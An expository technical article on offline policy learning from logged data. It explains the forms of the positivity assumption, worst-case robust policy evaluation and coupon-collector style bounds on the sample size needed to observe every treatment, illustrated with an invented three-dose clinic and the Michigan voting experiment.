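# Positivity in Offline Policy Learning and Worst-Case Analysis over Unseen Treatment Values

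## What is offline policy learning, and what does a worst-case analysis bound?

Offline policy learning is the task of choosing a rule for assigning treatments from data collected under an earlier rule. A hospital may have years of prescriptions and results and want a better prescribing rule. A website may have logs of the advertisements it displayed and the clicks that followed. In both cases the analyst has to judge a new rule from what happened under the old one, without trying it out. Analysts usually work this way because testing a new rule on real users can be expensive and slow (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*), or because experiments raise ethical concerns, which often lead medical researchers to use existing patient records. More recently, *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026)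 describes a way to use tutoring systems' logs to learn rules for choosing students' questions, with no new experiments on students.

The context, x, is what the decision-maker knows about a case before treating it. The treatment, a, is the option chosen, and the outcome, Y, is the result, with higher values better. (Much of the theory comes from the study of "contextual bandits" in machine learning, where treatments are called "actions" and outcomes are called "rewards".) A policy is a rule π that gives, for each context x, the probability π(a|x) of choosing treatment a. A deterministic policy always chooses the same treatment for a given context. The logging policy, π0, is the policy that assigned the treatments in the data, and the probability π0(a|x) is the propensity of treatment a in context x. The target policy, π, is the new policy the analyst wants to evaluate.

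*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six settings, and the one here is the simplest. The logging policy stays fixed, the cases are independent, and treating one case has no effect on the next.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a low dose and the patient improves. We can't observe what a high dose would have done for the same patient on the same day. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, where Y(a) is the outcome a case would have under treatment a. If there are three possible doses, every patient has three potential outcomes, but the log contains only the one for the dose the patient took. Each record is therefore a triple (x, a, y), and if the target policy would have chosen a treatment other than a, the log doesn't contain the outcome of that choice.

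Two assumptions connect the records with the potential outcomes. Consistency means the recorded outcome equals the potential outcome under the treatment the case received. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same context, the treatment received is independent of the potential outcomes.

Consistency can fail when one label covers several different treatments. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* gives the example of an active treatment recorded under a single code even though its starting time, dosage and duration all vary. Unconfoundedness fails when an unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a driving log that omits the weather. Bad conditions can affect both whether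 a driver brakes and how likely an accident is, so braking may look more dangerous than it is. A third assumption, positivity, requires the logging policy to have given every relevant treatment a non-zero chance in every kind of case.

### A clinic with three doses

For example, 60% of patients at an invented clinic have a mild form of an illness and 40% have a severe form. The doctors choose between no dose, a low dose and a high dose, and the outcome is a health score between 0 and 1. The last column gives the expected number of records per 1,000 patients.

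| Patients | Dose | Propensity | Mean outcome | Records per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | none | 0.70 | 0.8 | 420 |
| Mild | low | 0.25 | 0.7 | 150 |
| Mild | high | 0.05 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Severe | none | 0.20 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Severe | low | 0.50 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Severe | high | 0.30 | 0.7 | 120 |

The value of a policy is the expected outcome when that policy makes the choices:

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) μ(x, a)

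Here p(x) is the share of patients with context x, and μ(x, a) is the mean outcome of treatment a in that context. Under the logging policy, mild patients average 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.76, and severe patients average 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.50. The logging policy's value is therefore 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.656.

The target policy "none if mild, high if severe" gives each group the dose with the highest mean outcome, so no policy does better on these numbers. Its mean outcome is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76. (Mild patients also average 0.76 under the logging policy, but this is a coincidence.) Dudík and colleagues call this approach the direct method. It estimates the mean outcome of each treatment in each context, then averages those estimates according to the target policy's choices.

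Importance weighting reaches the same figure without estimating any of the six means. It multiplies each recorded outcome by an importance weight, the ratio π(a|x)/π0(a|x), and averages over all n records:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π0(aᵢ|xᵢ)] yᵢ

A mild patient who received no dose gets the weight 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The target policy would give no dose to every mild patient, but the clinic did so for only 70% of them, so each such record stands for about 1.43 patients. A severe patient on the high dose gets 1/0.30, or about 3.33. Every other record gets zero, because the target policy would never have made that choice. In 1,000 records, the weighted outcomes sum to 420 × (1/0.70) × 0.8 = 480 for the mild patients and 120 × (1/0.30) × 0.7 = 280 for the severe ones. Dividing the total of 760 by all 1,000 records, including the 460 with zero weight, gives an estimate of 0.76. As *Bayesian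 Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on the data only through the weights and the outcomes received.

The two routes give the same answer here because the table lists the true means and propensities. With real data, any error in the outcome model can bias the direct method's estimate, and the model may fit best in places that do not matter to the target policy. Importance weighting needs only the propensities, which the people running a website or trial often know, but its estimates vary much more from sample to sample, especially when the target policy is very different from the logging policy. The "doubly robust" estimator that Dudík and colleagues study starts from the direct estimate and adds a weighted correction for its errors on the recorded cases. It is unbiased if either the outcome model or the propensities are accurate.

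Both routes depend on knowing the context. If the clinic gave every patient the same dose, the value would be 0.62 for the low dose, 0.58 for the high dose and 0.56 for no drug. An analyst who ignored severity and compared patients by the dose they received would find the reverse order, with averages of about 0.586 for the low dose, 0.66 for the high dose and 0.704 for no drug. Treatment would look useless or harmful because the doctors mostly withheld the drug from people who were going to do well anyway. Since severity is in the record, the analyst can compare patients of the same severity. If it were missing, unconfoundedness would fail, and more data of the same kind would not help.

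### From the value to the worst case

The figure of 0.76 holds for patients like those in the log, on a drug that works as it did then. Much of the theory assumes that such conditions still hold when the policy is used. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of policy choice in economics, Opocher (2026) writes that the mainstream approach implicitly assumes that the learning sample comes from the same distribution as the population in which the policy will apply. In practice, governments design welfare programmes in one set of counties and run them in others, an example Mandal (2026) uses to motivate a worst-case method in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*.

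Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of contexts. For example, at a second clinic with only 30% mild patients, the policy "none if mild, high if severe" would be worth 0.73. Concept drift is a change in how outcomes depend on context and treatment, as would happen if the high dose helped severe patients less at the second clinic than at the first.

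A worst-case analysis replaces the single distribution with an uncertainty set U, the collection of distributions that the analyst considers possible. The worst-case value of a policy is its lowest expected outcome over that set:

inf over P in U of E_P[Y(π)]

"Inf", for infimum, is the minimum, or the limit that the values approach if no distribution in the set quite attains it. Robust learning then picks, from the policies on offer, the one with the highest worst-case value:

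arg max over π of ( inf over P in U of E_P[Y(π)] )

Suppose the first clinic keeps its mix of 60% mild and 40% severe patients, and its staff trust every number in the table except the high dose's mean outcome for severe patients, which could in future be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. The policy "none if mild, high if severe" then has a worst-case value of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The policy "none if mild, low if severe" has a value of 0.68 regardless, because it doesn't use the high dose. Robust learning therefore chooses the low dose for severe patients, which gives up 0.08 if the high dose turns out to work as well as before. Blanchet and colleagues compare this kind of loss to an insurance premium.

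The worst-case value is a lower bound on the expected outcome only if the true distribution lies in U. It does not bound regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the true distribution, which is the usual criterion in the work that Opocher reviews. The two criteria can favour different policies. In the example, giving severe patients the high dose leads to a regret of at most 0.04, reached when its mean is 0.4 and the low dose would have given 0.5. Giving them the low dose can lead to a regret of 0.08. Someone choosing between these two policies to minimise the largest regret would therefore keep the high dose.

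The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of U. Blanchet and colleagues include every distribution within a radius δ of the one behind the data, measuring distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They suggest setting δ either by measuring how much past data from different regions differ, or by computing the robust value for a range of radii and taking the largest radius whose reduction in value the decision-maker will accept. Mandal uses a narrower set, in which only the distribution of contexts may change and the effect of treatment within each context stays fixed.

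### Uncertainty about mechanisms

A radius around the data does not account for which changes are causally plausible. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2026), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, start instead from the fact that people often know the general structure of causes and effects without knowing the exact relationships. In their example, doctors know that high LDL cholesterol raises the risk of a heart attack or similar event, but may not know by exactly how much. A structural equation model expresses such knowledge as a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and noise.

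One equation is enough for the severe patients in the clinic. Let L be the concentration of the drug in the blood, on a scale where no dose gives 0, the low dose 0.6 and the high dose 1. Then

Y = 0.2 + βL + ε, with β = 0.5

where ε is noise that averages zero. The equation reproduces the three means in the table: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

The equation and the distribution of ε together give the mechanism of Y, which is its conditional distribution given its direct causes. L is the intervened variable, because the dose sets its value. Y is a descendant of L, meaning that L affects it directly or through other variables. Severity is not a descendant of L, because the dose doesn't change how ill the patient was on arrival. In some models, no variable lies between treatment and outcome, and the outcome is itself the intervened variable. Avery and colleagues treat data from a Michigan voting experiment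 this way. The treatment was one of four kinds of letter, each with propensity 1/9, or no letter, with propensity 5/9. The outcome was whether the person voted, minus a simulated printing cost.

In this approach the uncertainty set consists of ranges for the coefficients, the intercepts and the noise. Avery and colleagues fit the equations separately to parts of the data, such as different cities, and take the smallest and largest value of each coefficient as its limits. If the clinic did this and found β between 0.2 and 0.5, the high dose would have a mean outcome between 0.4 and 0.7 for severe patients, the same range as before. But the low dose's mean outcome would now vary too, between 0.32 and 0.5, because the same slope determines both. With no dose for mild patients, the worst-case value is 0.64 if severe patients get the high dose and 0.608 if they get the low one, so robust learning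 goes back to the high dose. Its choice changes, even though the range for the high dose is the same, because the outcomes of both doses are now assumed to depend on the same uncertain slope.

The straight line also gives a prediction for a concentration of 0.8, which no severe patient in the log had. A different mechanism could match the line at 0, 0.6 and 1 but drop sharply at 0.8, and the clinic's records would be the same. If U contains such mechanisms, a policy that brings patients to 0.8 has a far lower worst-case value than the line suggests. If U excludes them, the analyst must justify the exclusion. Avery and colleagues give the reason that, under positivity and with sufficient data, every value of the intervened variable has already occurred, and a new policy can only make some values more frequent than others. Is this reason sufficient, or must the worst case allow for treatment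 values absent from the data?

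## What exactly does positivity require?

"Positivity" can refer to any of several conditions on the propensities π0(a|x). These conditions differ in which propensities must be above zero and by how much. Whether a worst-case analysis can ignore unseen treatment values depends partly on which condition holds.

### One policy or every policy

The weakest version applies to a single target policy. Wherever that policy might choose a treatment, the logging policy must have had some chance of choosing it too:

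π(a|x) > 0 implies π0(a|x) > 0, for every context x that occurs

The need for this appears when the analyst replaces potential outcomes with recorded ones. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out the steps for a policy that gives everyone the same treatment a:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ p(x) E[Y(a) | x]

= Σₓ p(x) E[Y(a) | A = a, x]

= Σₓ p(x) E[Y | A = a, x]

The first line averages over contexts. The second looks only at cases that received a, which unconfoundedness allows, and the third uses consistency to put the recorded outcome in place of the potential one. But the second line also assumes that such cases exist. The mean outcome among them is

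E[Y | A = a, x] = E[Y · 1(A = a) | x] / π0(a|x)

where 1(A = a) equals 1 for cases that received a and 0 for the rest. If the propensity is zero, this is 0/0 and has no value. For a general policy, each of these means has the weight π(a|x), so an undefined mean does no harm if the target policy never chooses that treatment in that context.

Suppose the clinic's doctors had never given mild patients the high dose. The analyst could still evaluate "none if mild, high if severe", which is worth 0.76 as before. The analyst could not evaluate "high for everyone", because 60% of patients are mild and the log does not determine their mean outcome on the high dose. Importance weighting would still produce an estimate without an error, since no record has the missing combination and so no division by zero occurs. That estimate would include only the severe patients' share, 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If mild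 patients would average 0.5 on the high dose, the true value is 0.58.

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) defines the "unsupported action set" as the treatments that the target policy may choose but the logging policy never does. The bias of importance weighting depends on how much probability the target policy gives these treatments. The doubly robust estimator relies only on its outcome model for them, so its bias depends on the model's error for them, which cannot be corrected using the logged data.

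A stronger version, full positivity, requires every treatment to have a non-zero propensity in every context that occurs. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) credits it to *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983). Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, full positivity identifies the value of every policy that chooses among the treatments in the log. This helps in policy learning, where the analyst does not know in advance which policy will come out best. For a short list of candidate policies, checking the weaker condition for each one is enough. Tamano typically requires full positivity for learning by gradient steps, because the policies in that search give every treatment some probability.

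Research on causal graphs often makes an even stronger assumption. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) requires every combination of values of the model's variables to have positive probability, and shows that ignoring this requirement can lead to wrong conclusions about what the data identify. The clinic would violate the requirement if its model included the drug's concentration in the blood, because the dose fixes the concentration exactly and a low dose never occurs with a concentration of 1.

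### Uniform overlap

Uniform overlap requires a floor under all the propensities:

π0(a|x) ≥ η > 0, for every treatment a and context x

Blanchet and colleagues assume this floor for their robust method, and Ge and colleagues use a similar condition in their review. D'Amour and colleagues call the assumption "strict overlap", while Zivich and colleagues include such a floor in their basic definition of positivity.

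If there are finitely many contexts and treatments, full positivity implies uniform overlap, since η can be the smallest propensity, which is 0.05 at the clinic. When contexts are continuous, full positivity can hold without uniform overlap. Suppose severity is a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the propensity of the high dose equals the score. Every patient with a score above zero has some chance of the high dose, but no single positive η lies below all the propensities. For the policy "high for everyone", the variance of the importance-weighted estimate depends on the average of 1/π0. Here that average is the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1, which is infinite.

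D'Amour and colleagues explain that full positivity is enough to identify an average treatment effect. Uniform overlap, which puts a floor under the propensity, is necessary to guarantee that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n across a broad family of distributions, with no assumption about the shape of the outcome model. Particular problems can still be manageable without that floor. For example, if the propensity were the square root of the score, the average of 1/π0 would be only 2.

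Uniform overlap is a demanding condition, though. Suppose a blood measurement is normally distributed among both treated and untreated patients. D'Amour and colleagues point out that it can then hold only if the two distributions are identical. If they differ at all, patients with extreme enough measurements have propensities arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

### Absolute continuity and continuous doses

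Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, give a more general definition. Any event with positive probability under the target policy must also have positive probability under the logging policy. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity and write it as

P_π ≪ P_π0

An event here can be any set of contexts, treatments and outcomes. When all of these are discrete, and contexts and outcomes arise in the same way under both policies, the definition reduces to the policy-relative condition above. The definition also covers changes in the patient population. If the log contains only adults, a plan to treat children does not satisfy the definition, whatever doses the adults received.

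The definition is most useful for treatments on a continuous scale. Suppose a different clinic's doses are spread evenly between 0 and 20 mg in every context, and the new policy gives everyone exactly 10 mg. A dose of exactly 10 mg has probability one under the new policy but probability zero under the logging policy, because an even spread over a continuous range gives any single dose probability zero. Absolute continuity therefore fails, even if the log has thousands of doses very close to 10 mg.

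A policy that lowers every dose by 10% satisfies the condition. The new doses are spread between 0 and 18 mg, and any range of doses with positive probability under the new policy also had positive probability under the old one. Raising every dose by 1 mg violates the condition, because 5% of patients would then receive between 20 and 21 mg, which nobody received before. Statisticians call rules that change the treatment a person would otherwise have received by a set formula modified treatment policies. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reducing everyone's pesticide exposure by 20%, and states positivity for these policies as absolute continuity within each context.

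To evaluate a fixed dose of a continuous treatment, such as 10 mg, many authors use a different condition. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, states positivity in terms of the conditional density of the treatment instead of its probability. A positive density around 10 mg means that a large enough log will contain doses close to 10 mg, but it doesn't determine the mean outcome at exactly 10 mg. Dawid and Constantinou (2013) note in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* that a conditional expectation can take any value on a set of histories with probability zero without changing the distribution of the data. The analyst must also assume that the mean outcome changes continuously with the dose.

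*Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (2024) notes that nonparametric estimates of a whole dose–response curve also converge more slowly than the 1/√n rate. The paper questions whether some fixed-dose policies make sense in practice, since it is hard to imagine an intervention that makes everybody exercise for exactly 30 minutes.

With several continuous treatments, positivity applies to their combinations. In the pesticide data that Koo and colleagues analyse, five of the seven pesticide classes have a correlation above 0.8 with another class. A policy that cuts one class and leaves the others unchanged can therefore produce combinations of exposures that hardly anyone in the data had, even though each exposure is common on its own.

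An analyst also has to specify which variable the condition applies to. At the clinic with three doses, every dose has a non-zero propensity for both mild and severe patients, so full positivity holds for the dose. It doesn't hold for the concentration of the drug in the blood, because no severe patient had a concentration of 0.8. If a new policy sets the concentration directly or introduces an intermediate dose, the positive propensities of the three old doses don't show whether positivity holds for the new policy's actions.

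### Sequences of treatments

Many treatments involve repeated decisions. In an example from Dawid and Didelez, doctors who prescribe anticoagulants test the patient's blood at intervals and adjust the dose in response. The context at each stage is then the whole history so far, including earlier treatments and the patient's reactions to them. Positivity requires that every history possible under the target policy also be possible under the logging policy.

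This requirement comes from how the value is computed. Dawid and Didelez start with the expected outcome after each complete history and work backwards to the start. At each stage they average over the treatments the target policy might choose, then over the observations that might have come just before. These steps use conditional distributions given the history so far, which cannot be estimated from the log if that history never occurs in it.

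Checking positivity at each stage separately can miss a violation. Suppose some patients receive a drug at the first visit and some at the second, but doctors always stop it after a bleed. The policy "continue whatever happens" can produce the sequence drug, bleed, drug, which the log never contains. The policy "continue unless there is a bleed" avoids the problem. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* makes the similar but more general point that positivity only concerns histories that are possible both in the data and under the new policy, so it can hold even when some patients in the data had no chance of treatment.

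### Treatments that cannot occur and treatments that happen not to

Positivity is a condition on probabilities, not on the records in a dataset. A treatment that is impossible for some group will be absent from that group's records in every sample, but a treatment that is only unlikely may also be absent from a particular sample by chance. Zivich and colleagues therefore distinguish deterministic positivity, which concerns the population, from stochastic positivity, which concerns a particular sample. Deterministic positivity is needed to identify the effect, and stochastic positivity is needed to estimate it from the sample without a model to fill the gap.

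Clinical guidelines create many structural violations, in which a treatment cannot occur for some people. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, notes that patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs. Sometimes the causal question itself is doubtful. Zivich and colleagues give the example of the effect of pregnancy on heart disease in the whole US population, much of which cannot become pregnant. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions the philosophical difficulty of potential outcomes under a treatment a person had no chance of receiving.

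The boundary can be unclear. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to patients with a recorded allergy, so the propensity is slightly above zero, but Zivich and colleagues still regard this as a structural violation. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) covers both problems with a single definition, which says a violation occurs when certain subgroups "rarely or never" receive some treatment of interest.

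Researchers often can't tell from the data alone whether a gap is structural or due to chance. In an invented sample from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one group received the treatment. They describe two populations that could have produced this sample: one in which nobody in the group could have gone untreated, and one in which each person had a 1% chance of going untreated. In the second population, 15 independent cases would all receive the treatment about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86). Telling the two populations apart requires knowing how people came to be treated. The difference matters because more data can eventually fill a chance gap, at least when the contexts are few and discrete, but will never fill a structural one.

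### How the data were collected

In a randomised experiment, the investigator sets the propensities. In the Michigan voting experiment, uniform overlap holds with η = 1/9, the propensity of each letter. This applies only to the people and treatments in the experiment.

Some websites and other automated systems explore deliberately. Under an "ε-greedy" rule, the system usually takes the option that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random from all k options. Every option then has a propensity of at least ε/k. With ε = 0.1 and five options, the minimum is 0.02. Blanchet and colleagues defend their overlap assumption partly by arguing that many operational policies include random exploration of this kind.

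Under a deterministic logging rule, by contrast, each propensity is either 0 or 1. If a clinic gives the high dose to everyone with a severity score above 0.5 and no dose to everyone else, both treatments may be common in the log, but the only policy that satisfies even the weakest version of positivity is the rule already in use. Real systems are often partly deterministic. Tamano mentions advertising systems that never display certain advertisements unless predefined criteria are met.

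In ordinary observational data, nobody set the propensities and usually nobody recorded them. Positivity may still hold, because doctors have different habits and patients have different preferences. But the analyst has to estimate the propensities and ask why similar patients received different treatments. If the reason also affects the outcome and isn't recorded, the variation that provides positivity also causes confounding.

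### Why positivity does not rule out confounding

Dawid and Constantinou describe a patient who happens to receive exactly the treatments a given policy would have prescribed. The doctor was not following the policy, and chose the treatments partly because of allergies or preferences not recorded in the data. The patient's record looks the same as one from a patient who was assigned to the policy. Without further assumptions, there is no reason to think the two kinds of record come from the same distribution.

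Overlap can improve as confounding gets worse. In the clinic example, if the record omitted severity, the propensities would be 0.50 for no dose, 0.35 for the low dose and 0.15 for the high dose, so the smallest propensity would rise from 0.05 to 0.15. But the comparison would then be the earlier misleading one, in which untreated patients appear to do best.

The two assumptions also differ in how far data can test them. Positivity concerns recorded contexts and treatments, and *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* calls it the only one of the three assumptions that researchers can check directly. Such a check can find a gap without revealing its cause, as the sample of 15 shows. Unconfoundedness concerns potential outcomes that nobody observed, and *Causal Foundation Models* describes it as untestable in practice.

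Analysts usually try to make unconfoundedness more plausible by recording more about each case. D'Amour and colleagues show that this also makes positivity harder to satisfy. The more the analyst knows about a person, the easier it is to predict their treatment, and a perfectly predictable treatment has a propensity of 0 or 1. With two treatments and η = 0.1, uniform overlap implies that no method can predict a person's treatment from the context with more than 90% accuracy.

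They also derive a limit on how much treated and untreated groups can differ. Suppose half of the cases receive treatment, η is 0.1, and the covariates (the variables that make up the context) are uncorrelated within each group, with variance one. The average difference between the groups' covariate means can be at most about 2.67/√p, where p is the number of covariates. That is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 covariates and 0.027 for 10,000. Groups in observational data may well differ by more than this. The limit is looser when the covariates are strongly correlated, because each additional covariate adds less information about the treatment.

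Not every variable that predicts treatment belongs in the context. Suppose one of two pharmacies doesn't stock the high dose, and the choice of pharmacy has no other connection with patients' health. Including the pharmacy in the context would give that pharmacy's patients zero propensity for the high dose without removing any confounding. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* argues that the propensity model should contain only the variables needed to control confounding or collider bias. Adjusting for a variable like the pharmacy makes estimates less precise and can increase bias if some confounding remains.

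### "Positive densities" in robust methods

Some robust bandit papers use a similarly named assumption about outcomes instead of treatments. Blanchet and colleagues assume that outcomes lie between 0 and some maximum M. Their "positive densities" assumption requires that, for every treatment and context, the conditional density of the potential outcome Y(a) is at least some b > 0 throughout that range. For discrete outcomes, each possible value must have a probability of at least b.

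The proof that the estimated worst-case value converges at the 1/√n rate uses this assumption. The worst distribution within the KL radius shifts probability towards low outcomes, and in an extreme case it puts all the probability on the lowest one. With continuous outcomes, the assumption rules that case out.

Their work also requires every distribution in the uncertainty set to be absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution that generated the data. There, absolute continuity relates a possible future environment to the past one, whereas in positivity it relates a target policy to the logging policy.

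Positivity and the assumption of positive densities can each hold without the other. If the high dose gave every severe patient a health score of exactly 0.7, positivity could still hold, but the scores would have no density. If no doctor ever prescribed the high dose, positivity would fail, but the scores it would have produced could still have a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1.

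## How much data does it take to have seen every treatment value?

A treatment with non-zero probability will almost certainly appear in the log eventually. The smaller the probability, the longer this usually takes, and positivity alone sets no lower limit on the probability.

### From a non-zero probability to a record

Each record contains a particular context x together with a particular treatment a with probability

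p = p(x) π0(a|x)

If the n records are independent, the chance that none of them contains this pair is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rarest pair at the three-dose clinic is a mild patient on the high dose, with p = 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A log of 100 records has no such patient about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

With K pairs, the chance that at least one is missing is no more than the sum of the K separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. If p_min is the probability of the rarest pair, then

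P(some pair is missing) ≤ K(1 − p_min)ⁿ ≤ K e^(−n·p_min)

The right-hand side is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(K/δ) / p_min

For the clinic's six pairs and δ = 0.01, this gives ln(600)/0.03, or about 214 records.

The formula is conservative because it uses the rarest pair's probability for every pair. Only one of the clinic's pairs has a probability as low as 0.03, and adding up the six pairs' actual chances of being missed shows that 152 records are enough. Anceaume, Busnel and colleagues (2015), in *Optimization results for a generalized coupon collector problem*, identify the slowest case for a given minimum probability, in which every item except one has that probability. A clinic with that distribution would need about 204 records, so the formula is nearly exact in that case.

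The "coupon collector problem" in that title is to find how many random draws it takes to complete a set of coupons. *On a Conjecture on Uniform Group Drawings in the Coupon Collector Problem* (2025) traces the problem to de Moivre and cites a proof by Boneh and Hofri that the average number of draws is lowest when all coupons are equally likely. If the clinic's six pairs were equally common, it would take 14.7 records on average to see them all, instead of about 38.

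All of these guarantees are probabilistic, so for any finite n there is some chance that a pair is missing. The calculation also assumes that the records are independent. If one doctor wrote all the high-dose prescriptions for mild patients and worked at the clinic only in some years, a log from the other years would contain no such prescriptions, however long it was.

Positivity also doesn't determine how large n must be. If the clinic gave mild patients the high dose with probability 0.0001, positivity would still hold, but the log would need about 77,000 records to have a 99% chance of including at least one mild patient who got the high dose. Uniform overlap puts a lower bound on the propensity but not on p(x), so a rare kind of patient can still be missing from the log.

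Seeing a pair once also takes much less data than estimating its mean outcome. About 620 records are needed for a 99% chance of seeing at least ten mild patients on the high dose, and ten outcomes still give only a rough average. Dawid and Constantinou note that even when positivity holds and all variables are discrete, good estimates may need "vast quantities" of data.

### The Michigan voting experiment

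The voting experiment is a favourable case because the investigators set the propensities themselves and the sample was large. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) studied 180,002 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary election. Each of four letters went to about 20,000 households, and 99,999 households received no letter. One letter only reminded people of their civic duty. Another told them researchers were studying whether they voted. A third listed the household's own voting record, and the last listed the neighbours' records as well.

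If each household's treatment had been drawn independently, the formula would give a 99% chance of seeing all five treatments within 56 households. Gerber and colleagues instead sorted the households by postal route and divided them into blocks of 18. Within each block they randomly chose two households for each letter and left the other ten without one, which gives the propensities of 1/9 and 5/9. Every block was therefore guaranteed to contain all five treatments.

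The blocks don't provide the same guarantee for each kind of voter. Avery and colleagues list eight covariates in their appendix, which combine as follows:

| Covariate | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Year of birth, in bins | 5 |
| Sex | 2 |
| Household size, capped at four | 4 |
| Whether the person voted in each of five earlier elections | 2⁵ = 32 |
| All combinations | 1,280 |

With five treatments and 1,280 kinds of voter, there are 6,400 pairs. If every kind of voter were equally common, each would appear with a given letter in one record out of 11,520. Under the formula, a 95% chance of seeing every pair then requires ln(6,400/0.05) × 11,520, or about 135,000 records.

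Blanchet and colleagues' full dataset is larger than that, with 180,002 voters, one from each household. But the kinds of voter are unlikely to be equally common, since people who vote in one election tend to vote in others. If one kind made up 1 in 100,000 voters, the full dataset would contain about two of them, and there would be an 82% chance that none of them had received a particular letter.

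Avery and colleagues also fit their equations to each city separately, and they say only that the smaller cities they chose have more than 2,000 records. A city with 2,000 records can't contain all 6,400 pairs, and it would contain only about a quarter of them even if all kinds of voter were equally common there.

The count also depends on which covariates the context includes. Avery and colleagues mention ten context variables in their main text but eight in the appendix. Blanchet and colleagues list ten, including the city and whether the person voted in the 2004 general election. The 2004 vote adds no new combinations, because Gerber and colleagues removed everyone who abstained in that election. The city has 101 values and would raise the number of possible pairs to 646,400, more than three times the number of records. Positivity would still hold for every kind of voter that exists, because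 the letters were assigned at random.

An analyst doesn't need to see every pair if they assume that different kinds of voter respond similarly. Gerber and colleagues found some evidence for this when they grouped people by household size and by how many of the five earlier elections they had voted in. The letters' effects on the underlying tendency to vote were roughly constant across these groups. If only household size and the number of past votes mattered, there would be 24 kinds of voter and 120 pairs, and about 1,700 records would be enough if the kinds were equally common. This smaller number relies on an assumption about outcomes that does not follow from positivity.

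### Many covariates in observational data

Recording more about each person makes each combination of recorded characteristics rarer. This doesn't change the propensities in a randomised experiment, but in observational data it can also move them towards 0 or 1.

Suppose half of a group of patients received a drug, and researchers recorded 100 independent yes/no characteristics, each present in 55% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones. A patient with none of the characteristics has odds of treatment of (0.45/0.50)¹⁰⁰, or a propensity of about 0.00003. Positivity holds, but the floor η can be at most about 0.00003. Such a patient would practically never occur, and a typical treated patient still has a propensity of about 0.62. With 1,000 such characteristics, however, a typical treated patient has a propensity of about 0.993, so even for ordinary patients, an untreated patient with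 the same characteristics is very rare.

D'Amour and colleagues prove that this happens whenever enough covariates each carry some new information about treatment. They measure the difference between treated and untreated patients by the KL divergence between their covariate distributions. When half the patients receive treatment, uniform overlap with floor η implies

KL ≤ (1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η)

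The limit is about 1.76 for η = 0.1, and it doesn't grow with the number of covariates. The divergence is a sum with one term per covariate, each measuring the information that covariate adds about treatment beyond the earlier ones. In the example, each covariate adds about 0.005, so about 350 of them exceed the limit. For uniform overlap to hold as the number of covariates grows, the average new information per covariate has to shrink towards zero.

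This can happen if most of the covariates played no part in the choice of treatment. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the propensity depends only on a summary of the covariates, uniform overlap for the summary implies uniform overlap for the full set. For example, if doctors choose treatments using only three test results, uniform overlap holds for all the covariates provided the doctors' choices vary enough among patients with the same three results. A randomised trial is the extreme case, because the propensity depends on no covariates.

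Structure in the outcomes can help too. D'Amour and colleagues note that if the treatment effect is the same for everyone, uniform overlap only has to hold for some fraction of the population, because the effect measured there applies to everyone else. The analyst is then relying on the assumption of a constant effect instead of on having seen every pair.

### Ten decisions in a row

When treatment is a sequence of decisions, the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the length of the sequence. Dawid and Constantinou write the probability of a complete history as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each observation and each treatment, so the propensities of the successive treatments are multiplied together.

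Suppose a doctor sees each patient ten times and on each visit either raises the dose or leaves it alone, with probability one half each. A new policy that specifies one choice for every history agrees with the doctor on all ten visits for only 1 patient in 1,024, because (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. A 95% chance of even one such patient requires about 3,070 patients. The result is very sensitive to the propensities:

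| Propensity of the policy's choice at each visit | Share of patients who match all ten choices |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 10 trillion |

These figures count only the treatments. If each visit also begins with a test that has two possible results, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories. Seeing all of them with 95% probability would take about 17.7 million patients, even if the histories were equally common.

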